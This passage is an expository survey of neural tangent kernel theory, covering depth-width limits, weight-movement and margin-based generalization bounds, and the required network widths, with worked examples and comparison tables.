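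Jacot and colleagues' limit keeps the depth fixed while the width goes to infinity. If depth and width grow together, the kernel needn't become deterministic. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' network, the random factor by which each layer multiplies a signal's squared length has mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the mean is still 1, but the average of the square is

(1 + 5/m)^L ≈ e^(5L/m).

The average square depends only on the ratio L/m. It is about 1.1 at L/m = 0.02, the earlier case of 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, and about 148 at L/m = 1, where most of the average comes from rare starts with very large signals.

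The tangent kernel is built from such signals. Hanin and Nica, and later Seleznova and Kutyniok, found that its variance becomes much larger than its mean when the ratio of depth to width is large. A single random network's kernel can then be far from the infinite-width formula. Doubling both the width and the depth does not help, because the ratio stays the same. The powers of L in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' bound keep the ratio extremely small, so their theorem does not cover such networks.

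Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, bounded the distance between the output distribution of an untrained random network and the Gaussian it approaches at infinite width. For a general class of activations and weights that need not be Gaussian, the proof allows the depth to grow only as fast as (log₂ m)^(1/3), which is 2.7 for a million neurons per layer, ignoring the constant. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a single input, the bound is of order L/m, which agrees with the calculation above. Celli notes that the general bound isn't sharp in such cases.

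A different problem appears if the width goes to infinity first and the depth is increased afterwards. The kernel is then deterministic, but it gradually loses information about the inputs. If ρ is the correlation between two inputs' activations in one layer of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the correlation in the next layer is

√(1 − ρ²)/π + ρ/2 + ρ arcsin(ρ)/π.

The correlation ρ between two orthogonal inputs starts at 0 and rises to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 over four layers. In the limit of infinite depth, the normalised tangent kernel has the same value for every pair of distinct inputs. Kernel regression can still fit the training labels, but a new input is equally similar to every training example, so every new input receives the same prediction.

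St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that this makes the kernel useless for deep networks. They proved that the predictions remain well behaved and non-trivial if the depth and the stopping time of training grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. Their result holds for arbitrary data on the sphere, whereas earlier results of this kind needed inputs drawn from a distribution with a density. They let the width grow so much faster than the depth that the ratio of depth to width is essentially zero, so their result doesn't contradict the findings of Hanin and Nica or of Seleznova and Kutyniok.

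## Bounding error on new data by how far the weights move

The convergence theorems hold for both true and random labels, so they can't explain why a network trained on true labels does well on new data. Arora and colleagues calculated how far gradient descent has to move the weights of a two-layer ReLU network to fit a given set of labels. Their bound on the error on new data is smaller when this distance is smaller. The squared distance is close to yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of the n training labels, and one can calculate this expression from the training data without training a network.

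### The theorem and its conditions

The network has random, frozen output weights, and gradient descent trains its hidden weights on the squared loss. The theorem assumes the following:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ for such a sample is at least λ0 > 0.
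- The initialisation scale κ is at most of order λ0δ/n.
- The width m is at least 1/κ² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ.
- The step size η is at most of order λ0/n², and training lasts for at least order log(n/δ)/(ηλ0) steps.
- The loss that measures error on new data lies between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction, and never changes faster than the prediction does.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the random start, the expected loss on a new example is at most

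√(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ0δ)) / n)).

The absolute error, capped at 1, satisfies the condition on the loss. For labels of +1 and −1, the same bound holds for the probability of misclassifying a new input. To prove this, Arora and colleagues apply the theorem to a loss that equals 1 when the output has the wrong sign and falls linearly to zero as the output approaches the correct label. This loss is never smaller than the classification error.

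The conditions on the initialisation and the width are demanding. With 1,000 examples, λ0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, κ has to be around 10⁻⁶, ignoring the constant. The factor 1/κ² in the width is then about 10¹², before multiplying by the polynomial.

### How far the weights travel

The distance is easiest to calculate for the linearised network with its starting output set to zero. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the output at the n training inputs, taken at the starting weights, so that ZᵀZ = H(0). If θ(k) is the total change in the weights after k steps, the predictions are Zᵀθ(k), and a step of gradient descent is

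θ(k+1) − θ(k) = −ηZ(Zᵀθ(k) − y).

As in kernel regression, each step multiplies the vector of errors by I − ηH(0). The errors start at −y, so after k steps they are −(I − ηH(0))^k y, and the next step adds ηZ(I − ηH(0))^k y to the weights. The steps form a geometric series, and the sum of η(I − ηH(0))^k over all k is H(0)⁻¹. The total change is therefore

θ(∞) = Z H(0)⁻¹ y,

and its squared length is

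yᵀH(0)⁻¹ZᵀZ H(0)⁻¹y = yᵀH(0)⁻¹y.

In a wide network, H(0) is close to H∞. Let v_i be the unit eigenvectors of H∞ and λ_i their eigenvalues. The squared distance the weights move is about Σ_i (v_i · y)²/λ_i, so fitting the component of the labels along an eigenvector takes more movement when its eigenvalue is small.

The same quantities determine the speed of training. Arora and colleagues proved that, for small κ and large m, the length of the error vector after k steps is

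√(Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i · y)²),

up to a chosen accuracy. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are both quick to fit and close to the starting weights. Random labels have, on average, equal components along all the eigenvectors, including the slow ones. This explains why Zhang and colleagues' networks took longer to fit random labels, at least for networks in the kernel regime.

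The actual network differs slightly from its linearisation. Its weights move a total distance of at most

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) + O(nκ/(λ0δ)) + poly(n, 1/λ0, 1/δ)/(mκ²)^(1/4).

The second term comes from the random starting output, which training has to cancel. The condition on κ keeps this term below a constant. The last term accounts for the neurons that switch on or off and for the difference between H(0) and H∞. It shrinks as mκ² grows, so the theorem requires a width of 1/κ² times a polynomial.

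Du and colleagues bounded the movement of each neuron by order n/(√m λ0 √δ). Combined over all m neurons, this bounds the total distance by order n/(λ0√δ), whatever the labels. The main term of the new bound is at most √(n/λ0), and for some labels it stays constant as n grows.

### From distance to error

The Rademacher complexity of a class of networks is the average, over random signs ε_i, of the largest value that (1/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) can reach for networks f in the class. The class here contains all networks whose weights are within a total distance B of their initial values and in which no single neuron has moved further than R.

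If no neuron switches, the output on x_i is the inner product of the weights with column i of Z. The contribution of the starting weights averages to zero over the signs. A change θ in the weights contributes θ · (Zε), which is at most B‖Zε‖. On average, ‖Zε‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of Z's columns, because the products between different examples cancel. The squared length of column i is the share of neurons that are on for x_i, which is about 1/2. The complexity is therefore at most about

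(1/n) × B × √(n/2) = B/√(2n).

Neurons that can switch on or off add an error of order R²√m/κ + R, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Since R is of order 1/√m for fixed data, this error goes to zero as the width m grows.

A standard theorem on Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between expected loss and average training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most 2 × (complexity) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) for every function in the class. Doubling the complexity term B/√(2n) gives √(2B²/n), and substituting yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y for B² gives the main term of the bound. The training loss adds at most 1/√n after the required number of steps.

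The standard theorem applies only to a class chosen before the sample is drawn, but B depends on the sample's labels. Arora and colleagues therefore apply it to all the classes with B = 1, 2, 3, and so on up to order √(n/λ0), then use the smallest class that contains the trained network. Covering all these classes adds only the logarithm in the bound.

### Why the width drops out

Neither factor in the complexity depends on the network's width, whereas classical bounds that count weights get worse as the network gets wider. The squared length of each column of Z is an average over neurons, and so is every entry of H(0), which determines the distance the weights move. In a wider network, the total movement is the same but each neuron moves less.

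The bound is independent of network width only above the very large minimum width. Even there, test error could change as the network widens, because the theorem only gives an upper bound on it.

The result is close to a classical guarantee for kernel regression. The quantity yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the squared norm of the function that kernel regression finds, and functions with a limited norm obey the same complexity bound. Arora and colleagues extended this guarantee to a network of finite width, and Cao and Gu later proved a counterpart for deep networks. The theorem therefore can't explain any advantage a network has over its kernel. If training moved the neurons far enough to change the features, the proof would no longer cover the network.

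### The bound for two training points

For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, H∞ has eigenvalue 2/3 along (1, 1) and 1/3 along (1, −1). Both label vectors have squared length 2, so yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is 2/(2/3) = 3 for equal labels and 2/(1/3) = 6 for opposite labels.

| Angle between inputs | Labels | yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y | Main term of the bound, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.7 |
| 60 degrees | (1, −1) | 6 | 2.4 |
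| 0.1 radians | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 radians | (1, −1) | 109 | 10.4 |

Moving the inputs closer together slightly reduces yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y for equal labels and makes it about 18 times as large for opposite labels. The loss can't exceed 1, so all four bounds are uninformative at this sample size. The bound becomes useful only if yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y grows more slowly than n.

### Functions with a bounded cost

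Arora and colleagues proved that the cost doesn't grow at all when the labels are y_i = α(β · x_i)^p, where p is 1 or an even number. For such labels,

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p.

The proof expands H∞ as a power series whose terms have no negative eigenvalues, so for every vector u, uᵀH∞u is at least as large as the same expression for any single term. Inverting the matrices reverses the comparison. If the labels are a linear function of the inputs, y_i = αβᵀx_i, comparing H∞ with the linear term, x_i · x_j/4, shows that yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at most 4α²‖β‖². If α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the main term of the bound is at most √(8/n), which is below 0.1 for more than 800 examples.

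The input dimension d does not appear in this result, but it affects the size of the labels. When inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, β · x is typically about ‖β‖/√d. For labels to be of order 1, ‖β‖² must therefore be of order d, so the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to d for a linear function and to d^p for (β · x)^p.

The square root of the complexity measure is a norm, so it obeys the triangle inequality, and the result extends to sums of these functions. For a quadratic function xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A, the norm is at most six times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. For cos(β · x) − 1, adding up the Taylor series gives a norm of at most 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖. This bound is about 3.5 for ‖β‖ = 1 and about 330,000 for ‖β‖ = 10. By this estimate, getting the main term of the error bound below 0.1 would take about 2,500 examples for ‖β‖ = 1 and about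 2 × 10^13 for ‖β‖ = 10.

Odd powers above 1 are missing because the network has no bias terms. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the network's output is a linear function of x plus an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. A cubic such as (β · x)³ is odd but not linear, so no choice of weights can represent it on the whole sphere. The kernel has the same limitation because its power series contains only the linear term and even powers.

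In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved this in terms of frequencies. For inputs on a circle, the network can represent cos θ and the even frequencies, but not cos 3θ, cos 5θ and so on. They fitted a 2,000-neuron network to 51 points of cos 3θ by adjusting only its output weights. The network matched all the points but was badly wrong between them. They also trained the hidden weights of a 4,000-neuron network on 1,001 points, and 1,800 steps did not significantly change the error for odd frequencies.

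These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' proof that λ0 is positive for any finite set of non-parallel inputs. Basri and colleagues found that H∞ has very small eigenvalues for the odd frequencies, so fitting them is possible in principle but extremely slow. Small eigenvalues also make yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y large, so the bound correctly does not guarantee a low error.

Adding a constant coordinate to every input solves the problem. Writing z for β · x, we have

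z³ = [(z + 1)⁴ − (z − 1)⁴]/8 − z.

With the extra coordinate, z + 1 and z − 1 are linear functions of the input. The cubic is then a sum of two fourth powers and a linear function, all of which the theorem covers.

### What noise does to the bound

For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is Σ_i 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues of H∞ sum to n/2, so this average is at least 2n, which makes the main term of the bound at least 2. The bound should be large here because no method can predict random labels.

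A small amount of label noise also makes the bound much looser. Suppose each label is flipped with probability q. The flips alone contribute at least 8q(1 − q)n to the average of yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels and H^∞ is the kernel matrix. This corresponds to a main term of 4√(q(1 − q)). With 1% of the labels flipped, the main term is about 0.4, although the best possible classifier errs on only 1% of new cases. With about 7% flipped, it exceeds 1. More data doesn't help, because the contribution from the flips grows in proportion to n.

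Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) write in *Regularization Matters* that the guarantee holds only for noiseless data. Strictly speaking, the inequality holds for any labels, but it guarantees a vanishing error only when the labels have almost no noise.

Hu and colleagues also showed that noisy labels can make the trained network itself inaccurate, as well as weakening the bound. They took the same network, with inputs uniform on the sphere and labels equal to a fixed function f* plus random noise. Their conditions on width, step size and initialisation have the same form as those of Arora and colleagues. If training lasts for more than order log n/(ηλ0) steps, the expected squared distance between the network and f* stays above a positive constant, however large n is. The theorem of Arora and colleagues requires about the same number of steps, so a network trained for long enough to meet that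 requirement also fits enough noise to miss f*. The result concerns the distance to f*, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output could still do well.

Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights avoids this failure. For kernel regression trained by gradient descent, Hu and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping time reduces the expected squared error to order n^(−d/(2d−1)), the best possible rate for functions with a finite kernel norm. A network trained with a suitable penalty on the squared weights reaches the same rate. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* develops methods close to penalised kernel regression, which performed similarly to early stopping in its 2019 experiments.

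### The objection to uniform convergence

The step from distance to error uses uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and expected error for all functions in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this technique can fail even for the smallest relevant class, which contains only the functions that the training algorithm produces on a collection of training sets with total probability 1 − δ.

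Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a noise part of D Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and a single pass of gradient descent adds y_i x_i for every training example. The outcome is easy to calculate:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n, so the classifier is nearly always right.
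- On a training input, the noise part also matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32y, for a total of about 36y.
- If the noise part of a training input is reversed, the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every such input wrong.

The reversed training set is as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for every classifier. When δ is at most 1/4, some classifier and its reversed training set both remain. That classifier has an expected error below ε but an error of 1 on the reversed set, so the uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

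The bound from weight movement fails on this example too. For a general linear model with Gram matrix K, the bound's main term is 2√(yᵀK⁻¹y × tr K)/n, where tr K is the sum of K's diagonal entries. Here yᵀK⁻¹y is about n/36 and tr K is about 32n, so the term is roughly 1.9 for any n. The weights move nearly all of their distance to fit noise, and this movement has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

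Nagarajan and Kolter's result is consistent with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which guarantees a small error only when the weights move a short distance. In the linear example, the signal weakens and the number of noise coordinates rises as the sample size n increases, so the data distribution changes with n. For a fixed function such as β · x, the distance stays bounded and uniform convergence gives a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter say that the example isn't meant to model linearised networks. They prove that a bound can be useless even when the error is small, but not that this happens on every dataset.

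To show that the effect also occurs in ordinary training, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these new points, though they follow the same distribution as the training set.

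The argument also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, though Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques all produce such bounds. It doesn't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, the remedy that Hu and colleagues analyse. It also doesn't conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explain, learnability requires more than good performance by one algorithm on one distribution.

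Nagarajan and Kolter also measured how far the weights move in deep ReLU networks trained on MNIST with the squared loss. The distance from the starting weights grew roughly as n^0.35, while the test error fell as n^(−0.38). If the distance in the two-layer bound grew at the same rate, distance/√n would fall only as n^(−0.15). Halving the bound would then take about 100 times as many examples, whereas halving the measured test error took about six times as many. The comparison illustrates how a distance-based bound could fall more slowly than the real error, but it does not measure the two-layer bound itself, because these networks had several trained layers and did not meet the theorem's conditions.

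## Bounding error on new data by the target function or the margin

The bound from weight movement grows with how far the weights must move to fit every label exactly, so even a few wrong labels make it much looser. Another family of proofs starts from a good reference model whose weights are close to the random initialisation, and shows that gradient descent does nearly as well. Training doesn't have to find the reference model or reach zero error, and most of these theorems don't need a positive λ0.

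### Competing with a reference model

Let J(W) be the average training loss and let W̄ be the weights of the reference model. After one step of gradient descent,

‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² = ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − 2η ∇J(W(t)) · (W(t) − W̄) + η² ‖∇J(W(t))‖².

If J were convex, the inner product would be at least J(W(t)) − J(W̄). As long as the current loss is clearly above that of the reference model, a small step therefore brings the weights closer to W̄. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so this can't continue for long. Summing over T steps shows that the average loss is at most

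J(W̄) + ‖W(0) − W̄‖² / (2ηT),

plus a term that is small for small steps.

Near the random start of a wide network, the output is almost linear in the weights, so a convex loss applied to it is almost convex in the weights, even though the network's loss is not convex in general. It is then enough to have a W̄ that has a low loss and lies close enough to the start.

### A smaller network as the target

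Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, compare the trained ReLU network with a smaller network that has smooth activations. For two layers and one output, this target function is

F*(x) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(u_i · x) (v_i · x), with i running from 1 to p.

The vectors u_i and v_i have length 1, and |a_i| ≤ 1. The inputs can have any distribution, as long as every input has length 1 and a last coordinate of 1/2. Setting v_i = (0, …, 0, 1) therefore makes the second factor constant and leaves an ordinary two-layer network.

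The cost of learning an activation φ(z) = Σ_i c_i z^i depends on how quickly its coefficients shrink. Two sums measure this, where C is a large constant and R limits the size of z:

- C_s(φ, R) = C Σ_i (i + 1)^1.75 R^i |c_i| controls the number of examples.
- C_ε(φ, R) = Σ_i [(CR)^i + (CR √(log(1/ε)/i))^i] |c_i| controls the width needed for accuracy ε. For i = 0, both powers equal 1.

Both sums give more weight to high powers of z, so they are large for rapidly oscillating functions. Without the factor C, C_s(φ, 1) is about 5.4 for sin z and about 770,000 for sin 10z.

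Let OPT be the expected loss of the best target network within a given size and complexity. For small ε, a width polynomial in C_ε(φ, 1) and 1/ε is enough for stochastic gradient descent to bring the expected loss, averaged over the steps, down to OPT + ε. This takes about p² C_s(φ, 1)²/ε² steps. Each step uses one example, so the number of examples is at most the number of steps and depends on the learner's width only through logarithms. The labels don't have to come from a target network, because noise in them only raises OPT.

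The proof builds the reference model out of random neurons. For any smooth φ and any unit vector u, there is a function h, never larger than C_ε(φ, 1) in absolute value, such that

E[1{w · x + b ≥ 0} h(w · u, b)]

is within ε of φ(u · x), where E averages over Gaussian w and b. Suppose each neuron's weights shift in the direction v by an amount proportional to h(w · u, b). The linearised output then changes by about φ(u · x)(v · x). With m neurons sharing the work, each shift is proportional to 1/m, so a wide network has a good approximation of the target close to its start. The neurons' on-or-off states barely change, so the two-layer theorem stays within the kernel regime.

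The constants make the required width impractically large. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang give 10^4 as an example value for C, and with that value C_ε(φ, 1) exceeds 10^4,300 even for sin z. The theorem also does not cover ReLU targets efficiently, because the smooth functions that approximate a ReLU to within ε have complexity 2^(O(1/ε)).

### Three layers and a second-order approximation

For three-layer learners, the target functions are sums of terms Φ_i(g_i(x)) q_i(x), where Φ_i is smooth and g_i and q_i are small two-layer networks with smooth activations. Each term can compose two non-linear functions and multiply the result by a third.

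Let W(0) and V(0) be the starting weights of the two hidden layers, and let W and V be their changes during training. If the first layer's on-or-off states stay fixed and the biases are left out, the second hidden layer receives

(V(0) + V) D (W(0) + W) x,

where the diagonal matrix D has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying out gives the starting value, two linear terms V(0)DWx and VDW(0)x, and a quadratic term VDWx. The tangent kernel keeps only the linear terms, so the changes in the two layers never interact. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang use the quadratic term to represent the target.

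Random signs isolate the quadratic term. Let Σ be a diagonal matrix whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. Replacing W by ΣW and V by VΣ makes the linear terms average to zero. The signs cancel in the quadratic term because VΣDΣW = VDW.

Suppose the current loss is well above the target's and the weights move a short distance along such a randomly signed direction. On average, the first-order effect on the loss is zero but the second-order effect lowers it, unless shrinking the weights already lowers the loss. The loss therefore curves downwards in some direction, so the current weights can't be a local minimum. Earlier theorems guarantee that noisy stochastic gradient descent escapes such points. These theorems require second derivatives, but a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The algorithm therefore adds Gaussian noise to the weights,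 which smooths the average loss.

With 99% probability, the final expected loss is at most (1 + c) OPT + ε, for any chosen constant c between 0 and 1/4. The proof requires a number of examples that grows polylogarithmically with the width m if the training objective includes the random signs, and as m^(3/2) if it does not. These signs resemble dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The algorithm also uses an unusual penalty that spreads the weight changes evenly over the neurons, but replacing it with ordinary weight decay made no real difference to the test error in an experiment on synthetic data.

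The three-layer proof works outside the kernel regime. As many as m^0.999 neurons in the second hidden layer can switch on or off during training, which can change the output by about m^0.499. Resetting the neurons to their initial states after training would make the output meaningless. Later proofs that some networks learn certain functions more efficiently than any kernel method build on these techniques.

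### The best linearised network

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, drop the target network and compare training directly with the linearised network. Their class contains all functions

f(x; W(0)) + ∇f(x; W(0)) · θ

in which the part of θ belonging to each layer has length at most R/√m. Stochastic gradient descent passes once through n fresh examples, and the final network is a random choice among the n networks along the way. If the width is at least n^7 times a polynomial in R and L, the expected probability of misclassifying a new input is at most

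min_f (4/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i f(x_i)) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)),

where f ranges over the class and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic loss. A larger R admits better functions but increases the second term.

The reference-model argument bounds the total loss along the pass. Cao and Gu extend this result to new data by using the fact that the weights, when the algorithm reaches example i, depend only on earlier examples. The loss on example i is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss at those weights, and the average of n such estimates is close to the average expected loss with high probability.

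This step doesn't use uniform convergence, so Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to uniform convergence bounds doesn't apply. The tradeoff is that the theorem covers only a single pass over the training data, so it doesn't explain the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which were trained on the same images many times.

The factor n^7 comes from the linear approximation. The proof requires a width of order ε^(−14) to bring the average loss within ε of the reference model's, and the theorem sets ε to order 1/√n, which gives n^7.

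Cao and Gu also derive a deep-network version of the movement-based bound, L √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n) up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the infinite-width kernel matrix with all layers trained. Each entry of ỹ need only have the same sign as its label and an absolute value of at least 1, so an example far from the class boundary can have a larger target value if this makes the whole set easier to fit.

### Classes separated by a margin

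A width of n^7 is still far beyond practice. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, reduced the dependence on n to a logarithm for two-layer ReLU networks with frozen output weights, κ = 1 and logistic loss. They assume that the tangent kernel's features separate the two classes. More precisely, a function v must assign to each possible starting weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that

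y E[v(w) · x 1{w · x > 0}] ≥ γ

for every example (x, y). The number γ is the NTK margin. If each neuron shifts by a_r v(w_r)/√m, the weights together move a distance of at most 1. In a very wide linearised network, this moves every output by at least about γ towards the correct label. A random neuron is on with probability 1/2, so γ can't exceed 1/2.

For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, the best γ is about 0.46 for equal labels and 1/3 for opposite labels. When the inputs are 0.1 radians apart, it rises to nearly 0.5 for equal labels and falls to 0.04 for opposite ones. Near-duplicates therefore reduce the margin only when their labels differ, but they always reduce λ0.

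Ji and Telgarsky's theorem brings the average training loss below ε if

m ≥ 65,536 (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))² / γ^8.

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the network with the lowest training loss along the way misclassifies a new input with probability at most

2ε + 16 (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)) / (γ²√n) + 6 √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With γ = 1/3 and δ = ε = 0.1, the required width is about 19 billion neurons for two examples and 40 billion for a million. The width now barely grows with n, but the constant is large. For the two oppositely labelled examples 60 degrees apart, Du and colleagues' theorem requires only about 1.2 billion neurons at the same δ. The error bound is also loose, since its middle term doesn't fall below 0.1 until n reaches about 230 million.

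#### Why the width no longer grows with n

The reference model is W̄ = W(0) + BU, where U collects the shifts a_r v(w_r)/√m. Moving the weights from W(0) to W̄ shifts the outputs towards the correct labels by about Bγ. The logistic loss falls exponentially in Bγ, so a distance B of order 1/γ, times logarithmic factors, brings the loss below ε.

Let Q be the average absolute slope of the logistic loss over the examples. Every step moves the weights along U by at least about ηγQ/2. The reference-model argument shows that the weights stay within a distance of order B of their start, so the sum of ηQ over all steps is at most of order B/γ. A single neuron moves by at most ηQ/√m per step, so it moves by at most order B/(γ√m) in total. The corresponding bound from Du and colleagues has n/λ0 in place of B/γ.

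On a given input, the share of neurons that can switch is also of order B/(γ√m). These neurons can change the reference model's output by about B/γ times their share, and this change must stay well below the margin Bγ. The share must therefore be at most of order γ², which requires m to be at least of order B²/γ^6. Since B is of order 1/γ, the required width is of order 1/γ^8.

### How small the margin can be

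A width that is polylogarithmic in n helps only if γ doesn't shrink quickly as n grows. For arbitrary labels on inputs with separation s, no two of them nearly opposite, Ji and Telgarsky guarantee only that γ is at least s/(100n³). Substituting this into 1/γ^8 gives a width of order n^24/s^8, with the same exponents of n and s as in the first theorem for deep networks.

With random labels, γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9. The factor 1/γ^8 is then at least 160,000 n^4, and the error bound grows with n. But if a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ_0, then γ is at least γ_0/2 for any n.

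Ji and Telgarsky also study a parity problem. The first two of d coordinates are (±1, 0) for label 1 and (0, ±1) for label −1, and the remaining coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label. Dividing each input by √(d − 1) gives it length 1. If the first two coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the label is the product of their signs, so no linear classifier can solve the problem.

The shift v(w) depends on which of a neuron's first two weights is larger. If the first is larger, the neuron shifts along the first coordinate with the same sign as that weight. If the second is larger, the neuron shifts along the second coordinate with the opposite sign. This separates the classes with a margin of at least 1/(60d). For this choice of v, the margin must be of order 1/d because an informative coordinate has size about 1/√d, and its effect on whether a neuron is on is also of order 1/√d.

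There are 2^d possible inputs, so n can be exponentially large in d while 1/γ grows only like log n. But 1/γ^8 is very large even for small d. For d = 6, there are only 64 possible inputs, but the guaranteed margin is 1/360, which makes 1/γ^8 about 3 × 10^20.

Some dependence on γ is unavoidable for proofs of this kind. For d ≥ 20, Ji and Telgarsky found four inputs such that, with probability at least 1/2, the features of a random network with at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons fail to separate them. The width must therefore be at least of order 1/√γ, which is still far below 1/γ^8. The margin gives a much better estimate of the number of examples needed. It implies that about d² are enough for the infinitely wide kernel model, which matches a lower bound by Wei and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

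### Deeper networks and faster rates

Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on the fact that the output of a two-layer ReLU network with frozen output weights equals ∇f(x; W) · W exactly. This equality fails when several layers are trained, because doubling all their weights more than doubles the output. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, found that the linear approximation only needs to be accurate to within a constant, because changing an output by c multiplies its logistic loss by at most e^c.

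Their theorem shows that, with a width polynomial in R and L and polylogarithmic in n, gradient descent brings the training loss to at most three times that of the best function in Cao and Gu's linearised class. If the data have margin γ, a width of order L^22/γ^8 is sufficient. For full gradient descent, there are two bounds on the error on new data. The bound for narrow networks contains a factor of 4^L, which is about a million for ten layers. The other avoids this factor but has a term that shrinks with width only as m^(−1/6). For a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, the bound is polynomial in L and falls as 1/n when the best function's loss is negligible.

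Li, Guo, Lei and Ying improved the width to L^16/γ^8 in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. Their reference model is W̄ = W(0) + (2 log T/γ) W_*, where W_* has length 1 and separates the training data with margin γ. Each of its training losses is at most 1/T. They then show that

‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − ηJ(W(t)) + 3ηJ(W̄).

Summing over T steps gives an average training loss of order 1/(γ²T), up to logarithms and for a constant step size.

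They prove an average expected loss on new data of order L^6/(γ²n) when ηT is of order n. The improvement from 1/√n to 1/n comes from a complexity bound for smooth losses. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound limits the gap between training and expected loss to about √J × 𝓡 + 𝓡², where J is the training loss and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity. Both terms are of order 1/n because J is of order 1/n and 𝓡 is of order 1/√n.

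Li, Guo and colleagues list the width L^16/γ^8 next to this error bound in their comparison with earlier work, but that width covers only the training error. Their theorem for new data requires an additional factor of n³d. They leave open whether a polylogarithmic width would be enough for the complexity estimate.

For two-layer networks, *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra factor. According to Li, Guo and colleagues, it obtains an error of order 1/(γ²n) at a width of order 1/γ^8 by treating active and inactive neurons separately.

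Proofs for smooth activations reach similar rates by studying stability, or how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. If this change is small, the training and test errors must be close. For a smooth activation, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights shrink like 1/√m, which keeps two training runs close together when their data differ in one example. This argument doesn't work for the ReLU because its kink means these second derivatives don't exist everywhere.

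Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, assume that weights with training loss ε exist within a distance g(ε) of the initial weights. After T steps, a two-layer network then has a training error of order g(1/T)²/T and a generalisation error of order g(1/T)²/n, if its width is at least of order g(1/T)^4. With margin γ, the distance g(ε) is of order log(1/ε)/γ, so the required width is of order 1/γ^4 up to logarithms. In the parity problem with d = 6, this is about 2 × 10^10 instead of 3 × 10^20. The advantage disappears in deep networks, where a later stability proof requires a width of 1/γ^(6L+4) and its error bound grows exponentially with L.

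| Result | Network | Width | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Two layers, ReLU | 1/γ^8 | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Lei and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | 1/γ^8 | 1/(γ²n) |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Two layers, smooth | 1/γ^4 | 1/(γ²n) |
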